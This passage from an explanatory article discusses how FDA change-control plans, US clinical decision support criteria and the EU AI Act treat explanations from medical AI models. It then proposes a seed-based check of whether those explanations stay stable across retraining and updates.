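The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise some future changes to a device in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes, how it will develop and validate them, and their risks and benefits. Once FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each. The update in the example above could therefore reach wards without anyone at FDA seeing the new explanations.

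In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), FDA divided the methods into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. FDA issued a new edition in August 2025. A manufacturer whose device displays explanations could include a test of whether they change when the model is retrained, which would fit under performance evaluation. FDA guidance is not legally binding, so it cannot require such a test.

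Explanations have a more direct legal role in deciding which software counts as a medical device in the first place. Under US law, decision-support software escapes device regulation only if it meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns such as an ECG waveform.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
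3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, without relying primarily on the software.

Software that interprets X-rays or ECGs fails the first criterion, so it remains a device however good its heatmaps are. A model that uses only a patient's age and routine vital signs from separate visits could pass the first criterion, so the fourth would matter. The criteria as written include no test of stability. But a nurse reviewing the basis for a recommendation presumably wants clinical reasons, and in the hypothetical update those reasons changed with no change in the patient.

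According to the National Law Review, the FDA expects such software to give professionals relevant information about the patient, along with other knowns and unknowns. Equally accurate versions of the model give different main reasons, and a developer could reasonably count this as an unknown.

The European Union's AI Act also deals with explanations. As adopted in 2024, the Act classes AI as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that needs an outside body's assessment, or if its use is on a separate list, which includes triage of emergency patients. Article 13 requires providers of both kinds of system to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

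Article 86 applies only to uses on the list, and only when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It could cover an emergency triage system, but not an X-ray classifier that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device. Neither article requires providers to test whether explanations stay the same after retraining. A hospital might be able to satisfy Article 86 without feature attributions, by describing how staff used the system's output and what else they considered.

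### A check before release and after updates

A manufacturer or hospital can test how much a model's explanations change with retraining, without waiting for a regulator to ask. The following procedure combines methods from the retraining experiments. Its numbers are suggestions, because the right ones depend on how clinicians will use the explanations.

1. **Seeds.** Train ten networks with the release procedure and the same data, changing only the seed. One of them is the release candidate. Exclude any run in which training failed. If the product is an ensemble, train ten ensembles.
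2. **Patients.** Set aside a few hundred patients who will never be in any training data. Include plenty whom the model flags, since clinicians will mostly see explanations for them.
3. **Measure.** Choose one that matches the display. For a short list of reasons, use the overlap between the lists and check the signs. For a heatmap, use correlation or structural similarity at the resolution clinicians will see.
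4. **Baselines.** Measure how well repeated explanations of one fixed network agree, and how well explanations of different patients agree. For heatmaps, also compare trained networks with networks that have random weights.
5. **Spread.** Report the results patient by patient as well as on average.

Explaining ten networks can take more computation than training them. Arends and colleagues limited their test set to 250 patients because making attribution maps took far more computation than making predictions.

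The baselines show how to read the average. If $a$ is the average agreement between retrained networks on the same patient, an adjusted score is

$$\frac{a - b}{c - b}$$

where $c$ is the agreement between repeated explanations of one network, and $b$ is the agreement between explanations of different patients or with a random network, whichever is higher. Suppose retrained networks have an average correlation of 0.60. If $b$ is 0.35 and $c$ is 0.95, the adjusted score is 0.25 divided by 0.60, or about 0.42. The networks therefore achieve less than half of the agreement that was possible above the baseline, which the raw figure of 0.60 does not reveal.

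The spread can be measured by counting, for each patient, how many of the nine other networks give the same leading reason as the release candidate. An average of 6.3 could mean that nearly every patient has six or seven matches, or that 70 per cent have nine and 30 per cent have none. In the second case, the explanations are dependable for most patients and useless for the rest. In the ECG experiments, Grad-CAM's correlations between seeds also varied widely around their average, with a standard deviation of 0.39, the highest of the 12 methods.

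A team might require at least seven matches out of nine for at least 90 per cent of flagged patients, and it should choose the threshold before seeing the results. Nine comparisons give only a rough figure for any one patient. If 80 per cent of all possible retrained networks would agree with the release candidate about a patient, that patient will still have five or fewer matches about 9 per cent of the time.

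After an update, the team trains a few networks with the new procedure and generates explanations for the same patients again. It then compares the agreement between old and new networks with the agreement within each group. If the averages are 0.72 among old networks, 0.70 among new ones and 0.71 between the groups, the update has changed the explanations no more than a new seed would. An average of 0.45 between the groups would mean that the new data or software had changed what the model relies on. The team still needs to directly compare the two versions that clinicians see, one before the update and one after, because their explanations can differ noticeably even when the update itself had no effect.

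The team's response to a failed check should depend on the cause:

- If repeated explanations of one network disagree, the team should increase the number of samples that the attribution method uses.
- If the disagreement is between features that carry the same information, it should combine them in the display.
- If retrained networks still disagree, it can switch to a simpler model, or average the explanations and predictions of several networks, and then repeat the check.
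- If only some patients fail, the software can withhold the list of reasons for those patients and show the risk alone.
- If the predicted risks also change a lot between seeds, hiding the explanations is not enough, and the team should not release the model.

A model that relies on a strong shortcut could pass every step, so the team also has to edit suspicious features and test the model at other hospitals. If an update fails even though the networks within each group agree well, the team should hold it back until someone finds which change in the data or software caused the failure. If that change is legitimate, clinicians should hear before the new version goes live that the explanations they see will be different.
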